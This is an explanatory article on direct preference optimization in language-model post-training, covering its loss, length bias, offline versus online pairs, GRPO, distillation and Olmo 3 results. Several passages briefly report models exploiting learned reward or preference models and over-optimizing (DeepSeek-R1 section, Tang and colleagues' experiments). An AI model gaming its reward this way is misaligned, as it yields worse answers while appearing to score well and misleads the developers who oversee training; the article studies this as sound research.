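# The remaining uses of direct preference optimization in reasoning-era post-training

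## How direct preference optimization works and what displaced it

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better and the other as worse. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning that developers then used to turn raw text predictors into assistants. By 2024 it was a central step in many open recipes. In 2025 large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems became the central step in the leading published pipelines, and in 2026 many developers began to train several specialist models and distil them into one. DPO stayed in use in smaller roles within these pipelines, for reasons related to what its loss computes and what data it needs.

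### From text prediction to preferences

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities assigned to each of its tokens. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict the text in a vast collection of documents. Meta's Llama 3, for example, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. A pretrained model makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question by writing more questions. Post-training is all the training that follows, meant to make the model useful, safe or better at reasoning.

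Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. SFT shows the model only what to do, while a preference pair also includes an answer to avoid. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who wants to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The chosen answer apologises and offers a new deadline, while the rejected one advises the student to say they were busy and that professors have to deal with it. Pairs like this are often easier to collect than example answers, because people can tell which of two replies is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

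The older way to use such pairs had two steps. Developers first trained a reward model, which scores an answer roughly as a person would. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and each update made high-scoring answers more probable. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) begins its history with this recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also needs a network called a critic to estimate how well an answer is going (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Developers therefore had to run four networks: the language model, the reward model, the critic and a frozen copy of the starting model.

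### The DPO loss

DPO does away with the reward model, the critic and the sampling. For one prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta(y_c) - \beta\,\Delta(y_r)\right)$$

Here $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is an answer's log-ratio, with both probabilities conditioned on the prompt. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, which is usually the SFT model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each of the two terms in the bracket is an implicit reward, equal to β times an answer's log-ratio. It is positive if training has made the answer more probable than it was at the start.

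The formula comes out of the reinforcement-learning objective in a few steps. That objective is to find a model $\pi$ that maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty is there because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it has seen. This problem has an exact solution: multiply the reference probability of every answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

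$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Delta^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the log-ratio between this best possible model and the reference. The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is too large to compute. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how people choose, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. This leaves the probability of the human choice in terms of only the two language models. Fitting that probability to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood yields the DPO loss.

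If β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected answer −3, then the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3. The margin between them is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47. The loss was 0.69 at the first step, when both log-ratios were zero, so the model has made progress on this pair. The weight on the pair's update is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get weights above 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

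In the same example, setting β to 0.5 would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, so moving further from the reference model would reduce the loss only slightly. A large β therefore keeps the trained model near the reference, while a small one lets it move further away. The reference model provides a baseline, and dividing by its probability for each answer keeps the loss from penalizing answers that are improbable only because they are long or use rare words. Since the reference never changes, a developer can compute its probabilities once and store them, which halves peak memory, according to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

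The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer has become less probable than before. This is one of several limits of learning from fixed pairs.

### Why length matters

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token can add up to a large log-ratio in a long answer. Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training has raised the average log-probability per token by 0.02 in the chosen answer and 0.05 in the rejected one. Per token, the model has moved further towards the rejected answer, but the summed log-ratios are +8 for the chosen answer and +5 for the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the margin is +0.3 and the loss is 0.55, which is lower than at the start of training.

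Length-normalized DPO divides each implicit reward by $|y|$, the answer's number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\Delta(y_c)}{|y_c|} - \beta\,\frac{\Delta(y_r)}{|y_r|}\right)$$

Per-token averages are small, so β has to be much larger. At β = 5, the pair above has implicit rewards of 0.10 and 0.25, a margin of −0.15 and a loss of 0.77. The loss now reflects the model's incorrect ordering of the pair, and the update continues to correct it.

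DPO's tendency to make models wordy is well documented. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports it on two standard human-feedback datasets across a range of settings, and finds that adding a length penalty improved length-corrected win rates by up to 15–20%. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from the loss, because chosen answers in public datasets also tend to be longer. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) argues that the loss itself is at fault, because its derivative with respect to an answer's probability is larger in magnitude for the less probable answer, which is usually the longer one. This argument is not entirely convincing, since in terms of log-probabilities the two answers have equal weight and length enters only through the number of terms in each sum. Still, discounting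 the longer answer's extra tokens made responses 10–40% shorter than with ordinary DPO and raised benchmark scores. Normalizing the loss cannot remove a preference for long answers that is already in the data.

### The loss and the source of the pairs

The choice of loss is separate from the choice of when the answers are written, though discussions of DPO often conflate the two. In offline training, the answers exist before training starts, while in online training, the model being trained writes new ones as it goes. DPO was first published as an offline method, and most developers still run it that way, but the formula doesn't require it. In online DPO, the current model writes two answers, a judge picks the better one, the model takes a training step with the same DPO loss, and the process repeats.

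In practice, training recipes don't always fit neatly into offline or online. Meta ran six rounds of post-training for Llama 3, each with new preference pairs drawn largely from the best models of earlier rounds, so the data was fixed within a round but never far out of date. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, mixed 96,911 pairs written entirely by other models with 19,444 in which one answer came from its own SFT model. *Tulu 3* (2024) calls the second group on-policy, and adding such pairs raised average scores. These pairs were still offline, because the SFT model wrote its answers before DPO began.

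Lambert reviews several comparisons of DPO with reinforcement learning and puts DPO "a hair behind" in all of them. Some of those studies gave both methods the same preference data, but the reinforcement learning arm also trained on answers it generated during training, as the method requires. Any gap in those studies could come from the sampling as easily as from the loss function.

### Program-checked rewards, group scoring and distillation

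Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term coined in *Tülu 3*, replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. The program compares the result of a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs tests on code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a pretrained model with no SFT, rewarded only for correct answers and a required format, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in its reasoning training because a model heavily optimized against one finds ways to score well without answering well. Programs that check answers are harder to exploit, but they cannot judge tone, tact or whether to refuse, and preference pairs still carry information about these.

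GRPO (group relative policy optimization) uses rewards to update a model. It is often used with RLVR, but the rewards can also come from a reward model. The model generates a group of answers to one question, 16 in DeepSeek-R1, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and the reward is 1 or 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Updates then make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less, with a limit on the size of each update. The group mean replaces PPO's critic, so GRPO needs one fewer network. The model learns nothing from a question it always or never gets right, because every reward in the group equals the mean.

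On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own samples to match a teacher's token probabilities. The student writes an answer, and the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal for that token is log(0.1/0.5), about −1.6, and the update lowers the student's probability for it. Averaged over the student's own text, this minimizes the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher. Distillation gives a number for every token, whereas an outcome reward gives one number for an answer that may run to tens of thousands of tokens. It also avoids the mismatch, noted in *Latent-MOPD* (2026), between text a teacher wrote beforehand and what the student produces in use. The size of the signal may not matter much. In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), training worked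 about as well or better when the signal was just +1 if the teacher gave the token more probability than the student did, and −1 if it gave less.

DPO and on-policy distillation both use a log-ratio to compare the trained model with a second, frozen one. In DPO, the frozen model is the starting point that the trained model should stay close to, while distillation trains the model to match the frozen one.

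### How the recipes changed, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 DPO was central to post-training. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds, each consisting of reward modelling, SFT and DPO with β set to 0.1. It used the reward model only to select samples for SFT and did no online reinforcement learning. Meta had also tried PPO, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that DPO needed less compute at large scale and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Tülu 3, released four months later, used a simpler sequence of SFT, length-normalized DPO on roughly 270,000 to 330,000 pairs, and then RLVR. Lambert and Timbers summarize that year's open recipes as SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. This fits Tülu 3 but not Llama 3, which had no RLVR stage.

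DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, had no DPO stage. Its training started with a small SFT stage, followed by reinforcement learning on reasoning, another round of SFT on filtered samples, and a second round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek still used preference data, building 66,000 pairs matched for length to train a reward model for helpfulness. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer exposure made the model more likely to exploit them. Unlike R1, Olmo 3, an open reasoning model from late 2025, kept DPO between SFT and RLVR.

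The next change began with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026. Training one model on mathematics, code and tool use together tends to improve some skills while weakening others. Xiaomi instead trained a separate specialist for each domain, mostly by reinforcement learning, then combined them in a single student through on-policy distillation, with the relevant specialist as the teacher for each prompt. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports good but uneven results. The student's score rose from 89.3 to 94.1 on AIME 2025, matching its teacher, and from 67.8 to 73.4 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, just short of its teacher's 74.2. On BrowseComp, a web-search test, it reached only 45.4, compared with its teacher's 51.7. Its creative-writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, and the best available teacher in that domain was an earlier version of the student.

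Lambert and Timbers treat this multi-teacher pattern as the defining recipe of 2026, and the model reports largely support this view. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) states that distillation from more than ten specialists entirely replaced the previous model's mixed reinforcement-learning stage. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a broad RLVR stage between SFT and two rounds of distillation, which Lambert and Timbers omit from their account of NVIDIA's model. That stage covered domains from software engineering to chat and safety, and NVIDIA turned to specialists afterwards because each batch included so many domains that each contributed too few samples. Xiaomi's method by default adds ordinary outcome rewards to the teacher's signal. Reinforcement learning thus moved mostly into training the teachers, though some pipelines also kept it in the main line. None of the three reports describes a separate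 DPO stage in the main line.

The pattern spread quickly over the rest of the year. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven, with verifier rewards turned off during distillation. In *MOPD* (2026), students matched or beat their teachers on most benchmarks when the two shared an origin, but switching to a stronger mathematics teacher from outside made training unstable, and one variant collapsed around step 18. Lambert and Timbers name Kimi K2.5 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as models whose published recipes omit this distillation stage. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used it for Super but not for Lightning.

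This history relies on developers who publish their recipes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google provide no comparable stage-by-stage account for their closed models, and Lambert and Timbers say only that the closed recipes of 2024 used many stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Outside readers cannot tell whether a closed pipeline includes a DPO stage today or dropped one years ago. Claims about where DPO persists therefore apply only to documented models, most of which have open weights.

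## What a fixed set of preference pairs can and cannot teach

The gradient of the DPO loss shows what a model can learn from stored answers, and experiments since 2024 have measured how much worse it performs when it isn't trained on new answers it generates.

### What the gradient does to one pair

For one pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient of the DPO loss as

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, w\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r)\right], \qquad w = \sigma\left(\beta\Delta(y_r) - \beta\Delta(y_c)\right)$$

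Each gradient descent step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with the same weight $w$ on both. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so any opening tokens the two answers share cancel out, and the update acts only from the first token where they differ.

As the margin between a pair's two implicit rewards grows, the pair's weight in the gradient falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. A pair therefore contributes little once the model favors the chosen answer much more strongly than the reference model did. Because the margin measures change from the reference model, every pair has the same weight at the first step, even if the SFT model already assigned the chosen answer a far higher probability than the rejected one.

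The weight shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so no margin is ever large enough to satisfy the loss. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, models where training stops in practice. Suppose that updates on a pair become negligible once $\beta w$ falls below a threshold τ, which stands for noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. The gap between the two log-ratios then stops growing at

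$$\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

With τ = 0.0006, roughly Kruzhilov's estimate for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the formula predicts a gap of 424 at β = 0.002 and 275 at β = 0.01. The measured KL divergence from the reference model was also higher at β = 0.002 (0.83 per token) than at β = 0.01 (0.54). Below β = 0.0012, the gradient is under the threshold from the start and the model barely moves, so the usual rule that a smaller β lets the model move further fails there. These runs used plain gradient descent, and adaptive optimizers such as AdamW hide part of the effect.

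Kruzhilov also found runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence differed several-fold. A small β with a large gap can produce the same loss as a large β with a small gap. A developer who chooses β by comparing DPO losses can easily pick the wrong value.

### Mistakes that never appear in the pairs

Suppose an SFT model often drops a minus sign when it expands brackets, while the rejected answers come from a smaller model that mostly misreads the question. The DPO update makes misreading less probable, which helps little because the SFT model seldom misreads. Nothing in the update directly targets the dropped minus sign. The probability of that error can still change, because all answers depend on the same weights, but it could rise or fall.

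The original method partly avoided this problem. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the reference model had written both answers in each pair. When the pairs came from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues reduced the mismatch by first fine-tuning a reference model on the chosen answers. But even pairs that a model wrote itself go out of date. As training suppresses the faults found in the pairs, other faults make up a larger share of those that remain, and the pairs may contain no examples of them.

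*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives a more theoretical account. DPO estimates a reward from a limited number of comparisons, then optimizes it as if the estimate were exact. When two answers have almost equal estimated rewards but one estimate is much less certain, the answer with the more certain estimate is the safer choice, yet DPO still favours the one with the higher estimate. Its theoretical guarantees therefore require pairs that cover the answers of every policy the model could become, whereas methods that penalize uncertainty need coverage only of the policy they are meant to match.

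### Fresh samples, the loss and the reward

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, ran an early controlled test of how much fresh samples matter. Both the offline and online runs used IPO, a relative of DPO whose squared loss aims for a fixed gap instead of an ever larger one. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and labelled all the original pairs. The offline runs trained directly on these pairs. The online runs used them to train a smaller preference model, which then judged new answers from the model in training.

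Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, on four public datasets for summarization, helpfulness, chat and harmlessness. Online training generally won more comparisons at a given divergence and reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. The offline runs had the advantage of more tuning, because the researchers tried many hyperparameter settings for them and only one for the online runs.

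They then tested several explanations for the gap:

- Coverage: they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. This helped little except on the chat dataset, although the pairs were the same. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples need to be recent but not perfectly fresh.
- Quality: pairs written entirely by the strong, finished online model produced a weak offline model.
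- Loss: replacing IPO with plain imitation of the better answer left a gap on most datasets.
- Size: the gap narrowed only slowly as the trained model grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

Offline training improved most reliably when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. The offline models were better than the online ones at telling which answer in a stored pair was preferred, yet they wrote worse answers, so learning to rank text from other sources is evidently an indirect way to learn to write. These were small, older T5 models, so the mechanisms probably carry over to newer models better than the size of the gap between offline and online training does.

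*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights. It receives them after every update in online training, after every 5, 10 or 100 updates in semi-online training, and never in offline training. Because the offline pairs were still the starting model's own answers, the comparison isolates the effect of pairs going stale.

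For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair combined a random correct answer with a random incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored several answers to each of 1,000 user prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, and results on two chat benchmarks judged by GPT-4o. The mathematics and chat columns come from separately trained models.

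| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples added 5 points on Math500 and 23 on AlpacaEval when the loss and the source of rewards stayed the same. Changing the loss from online DPO to GRPO made no clear difference in mathematics, where the standard errors exceed the gap. In chat, each loss scored higher on one of the two benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge, and online DPO scored higher on both with an older GPT-4 as the judge. Most of DPO's disadvantage in this experiment therefore came from old samples. Samples up to 100 updates old were still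 good enough for mathematics, which is consistent with the shuffling result of Tang and colleagues, but the same setting was too unstable to use in chat.

The reward signal determined which skills improved. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, and training on mathematics alone raised the AlpacaEval score only to 36.2. A run with both rewards reached 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. Using fresh samples also requires a reward signal to evaluate each new answer. The reward model used for chat scored longer answers higher, and answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by choosing checkpoints on a length-adjusted reward.

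More recent work has not settled whether the result holds for other models. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with DPO, PPO, GRPO and other methods. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, DPO and GRPO differed by less than 0.1 on each model. This is weak evidence that sampling doesn't matter, because both methods stayed within 0.2 points of the starting models, which left little improvement to compare, and the study did not vary sample freshness separately from the method.

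### Over-optimization and when to stop

Over-optimization occurs when a model keeps improving on its training objective while its answers get worse. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, win rates rose and then fell as the model moved away from the SFT model, with both offline and online training. The online models peaked higher, but they also eventually exploited errors in the preference model used to judge them.

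The obvious remedy is to stop training early, but that requires a signal for when to stop. Barla and colleagues warn against using the loss on held-out pairs, because it measures how well the model ranks stored answers and is only loosely related to the quality of what it writes. A developer instead has to generate answers at several checkpoints and score them.

Even with good scores, one stopping point may not suit every task. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that as the number of training pairs increased, performance peaked at different points for different tasks, then declined. The team therefore tuned dataset size along with the learning rate, and read sample outputs before choosing a final model. Changing the mix of prompts is not a simple fix, since coding scores fell when the team added more coding prompts, apparently because those pairs contained too little useful contrast.

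Barla and colleagues propose a different remedy, PEPO. They split the pairs into separate subsets and train a small add-on to the model on each. Apart from some rescaling, an answer's probability is the lowest that any of these versions gives it, so an answer that one version overrates by chance gains little. PEPO improved on DPO for models from 7 to 34 billion parameters. Its formal guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers, and generating text requires running several versions of the model.

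### The added likelihood term

The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so the chosen one can become less probable during training, an effect called likelihood displacement. Tang and colleagues saw this in all their experiments, most sharply in offline training. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the preference pairs don't ensure that those are good.

A common safeguard is to add an imitation loss on the chosen answer:

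$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_c|}\log \pi_\theta(y_c)$$

The second term is the negative log-likelihood per token, the same loss that SFT uses, and α sets its strength. It penalizes lowering both probabilities together, and its gradient, unlike DPO's, does not shrink as the margin grows.

In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) tested the term on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 SFT model. Sixteen other models wrote answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the eight best and eight worst. Ordinary DPO used one random pair from these groups, while four group-wise losses used all sixteen answers at once. One of these losses, Margin, compares the average implicit reward of the good answers with that of the bad ones. All the losses were length-normalized, and each run made one pass through the data in 1,139 steps.

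Without the likelihood term, training collapsed under all four group-wise losses. With the Margin loss, the average mathematics score was 38.2 after 200 steps and 0.0 at the end. The other three peaked at 41 to 43 and finished between 0.1 and 3.1. With the term, all four finished above 46. Standard DPO on the same model finished at 42.8 without the term and 46.3 with it, so the zero is not a result for standard DPO. On a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, however, standard DPO fell from 19.5 to 10.8 without the term, and finished at 21.5 with the term at the same β.

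The term seems less important when the samples are fresh. Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from it in online and semi-online training on mathematics, where the probabilities of the chosen answers didn't fall much. But in an online experiment by Leng and colleagues, the term raised DPO's best average mathematics score from 43.5 to 45.7. The difference may be due to the starting models, since Leng and colleagues used a pretrained model and Lanchantin and colleagues used one already trained as an assistant.

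### When offline pairs should be enough

Offline pairs can still produce large gains. When Leng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with DPO on the best and worst answers to each prompt, its mathematics average rose from 32.0 to 51.1. Training on random pairs raised it to 46.5, and imitating only the good answers raised it to 40.4. The group-wise losses scored 51.1 to 52.6, little better than the best-and-worst pairs, so most of their advantage over random pairs probably came from stronger contrast. These scores come from the best checkpoints, which somewhat inflates the results for all the methods.

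The contrast between chosen and rejected answers mattered in the full Olmo 3 recipe too. Its developers first had better models write new answers for an older dataset, but the new pairs gave no improvement, probably because the rejected answers had become too good. They fixed this by adding weaker models and always rejecting the worst answer. They also used delta learning, which pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's. But Tang and colleagues found that a wider difference didn't help when both answers were far from what the SFT model would write. The Olmo results show that other models can write useful pairs, but they don't show how much better fresh samples would have done.

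The Olmo model may also have had unusual room to improve. Its developers built the SFT model from a checkpoint trained on long reasoning, so DPO may have drawn out ability it already had. The same dataset raised the Gemma model's average only from 19.5 to about 21, though that model is also smaller.

Together, the experiments suggest four conditions under which offline pairs should suffice. None of the studies varied all four, so these conditions are predictions to check against each use of DPO.

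1. The model can already produce the wanted behaviour, and training only has to make it more frequent. A developer can check this by sampling several answers from the SFT model and looking for good ones.
2. The chosen and rejected answers differ clearly in the quality that needs to change, and little in irrelevant ones such as length.
3. The rejected answers contain faults that the trained model actually makes. If its remaining errors after DPO are of a kind absent from the pairs, more passes over the same data are unlikely to fix them.
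4. The change is small enough to finish before over-optimization sets in, judged by newly generated answers on each task that matters. The chosen answers should also keep most of their probability, with the help of a likelihood term if necessary.

Even when all four conditions hold, online training may produce a higher-scoring model if generating new answers takes little compute and a program can check them reliably. Offline DPO is most useful when judging new answers is slow, expensive or easy to exploit, and a modest change in behaviour is enough.

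## Preference tuning before reinforcement learning in reasoning models

A reasoning model writes a long chain of working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Most developers of open reasoning models trained them by imitation, reinforcement learning or both, without preference tuning, though Hugging Face's SmolLM3 was an exception. The Allen Institute for AI put a DPO stage between SFT and RLVR when it trained Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3. The paper *Olmo 3* presents this stage as a source of reasoning ability, whereas earlier recipes used preference pairs mainly to fit a model to human taste. The institute released the weights after every stage and reported the results of leaving stages out, so outsiders can examine the claim.

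### The three stages of Olmo 3 Think

The institute trained a 7-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter model in the same order:

1. In SFT, the model imitated about 2.3 million examples, nearly all with reasoning traces. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote most of the traces for mathematics and code, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote those for chat and safety.
2. In DPO, it learned from up to 200,000 preference pairs. Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer, and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, wrote every rejected one, both with reasoning traces.
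3. In RLVR, it trained on about 105,000 prompts with a version of GRPO that has no KL penalty. Programs checked mathematics, code and precise instructions. A language model scored the chat answers, so the name RLVR fits only part of this stage.

In each DPO pair, the team labeled the larger model's answer as the chosen one, without having a judge compare the two, on the assumption that the larger model usually answers better. The team could not easily use the older method, in which a judge ranks answers from many models, because few open models showed their reasoning traces. It removed chosen answers that covered unsuitable topics or mentioned other developers' models, but did not filter the rejected answers, since a bad answer might increase the contrast between the two.

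Only about 10% of the prompts were mathematics and 12% code. The two largest shares came from real user conversations and a general preference collection. The team had chosen candidate mixes through experiments on answers without reasoning traces, which took less compute.

### Learning from the gap between two weak answers

These pairs are based on delta learning. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers, the delta, even when neither is better than what the model already writes. If so, SFT on the chosen answers should hurt the model or at best do nothing, while preference tuning on the pairs should train it to write better answers than the chosen ones.

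In their first experiment, they took a public preference dataset, removed every answer from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B, and trained two Llama models on the rest. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

The DPO gains are small, but they came from the same text that did clear damage as imitation data.

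A second experiment varied the number of bold section headings in an answer instead of its quality. Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 headings on average before tuning. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-heading answers chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model made nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, while pairs with equal counts left it at 6.1. The model had learned to add headings, but the pairs set no limit on how many. The result supports the hypothesis and also shows the risk of over-optimization.

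Geng and colleagues next tested the idea on a full recipe, Tülu 3. The Tülu 3 team had used large models to write the answers in its preference pairs and GPT-4o to rank them. The ranking cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always marked the 3B model's answer as preferred. The SFT model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks, and the 3B model averaged 57.5. DPO on the new pairs raised the SFT model's average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 pairs. DPO raised the average to 59.3 even when the preferred answers came from the 1.5B model, which itself averaged 45.8, and the rejected answers came from a 0.5B model.

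Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, scores rose with the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Two pairings, which preferred the 72B model's answers to those of the 32B and 14B models, made the student worse. In both, the chosen and rejected answers alike became less probable during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were much better than anything the student wrote, so DPO trained it to avoid good behaviour. Qwen3 0.6B is a safer source of rejected answers in this respect.

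### Why the gap can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its direction and the true one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's labels moves it, on average, towards that teacher's direction and away from the weaker one's. It starts to improve the student when

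$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

Here $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the errors, meaning the components of the three unit vectors perpendicular to the truth. The left side is positive whenever the stronger teacher is better than the weaker one, even if both are worse than the student. The right side is large only if the stronger teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker teacher does. In high dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the right side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs satisfy the condition in more than 2,000 dimensions.

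The assumption of unrelated errors is the weak point in applying this to language models, because two models from one family, trained on much the same text as the student, may well share its errors. The factor $1 - \alpha_0^2$ also shrinks as the student improves, so a strong student has less to gain from a given pair of teachers.

### Imitation against contrast on the same answers

The Olmo team tested the principle on a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model. One run continued SFT on the chosen answers, and the other applied DPO to the pairs. The table covers knowledge (MMLU and GPQA), general and logical reasoning (BigBenchHard, ZebraLogic and AGI Eval), contest mathematics (AIME), code (HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench) and following precise instructions (IFEval).

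| Benchmark | Qwen3 32B (chosen) | Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | Olmo SFT | Continued SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.8 | 55.8 | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| GPQA | 64.7 | 27.2 | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| BigBenchHard | 90.6 | 41.5 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 78.2 | 29.8 | 56.5 | 49.8 | 60.9 |
| AGI Eval | 90.2 | 59.2 | 76.4 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 80.3 | 11.2 | 71.0 | 61.0 | 75.7 |
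| AIME 2025 | 71.0 | 15.2 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| HumanEval+ | 90.9 | 14.8 | 88.1 | 83.4 | 91.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 89.6 | 34.4 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| IFEval | 87.4 | 62.3 | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |
| Average | 83.2 | 35.1 | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

Continued SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven of them, with the largest gains in mathematics and code, but lowered the IFEval score by 4.5 points. Both runs used the same chosen answers, so the difference must come from the rejected answers and the way the DPO loss uses them.

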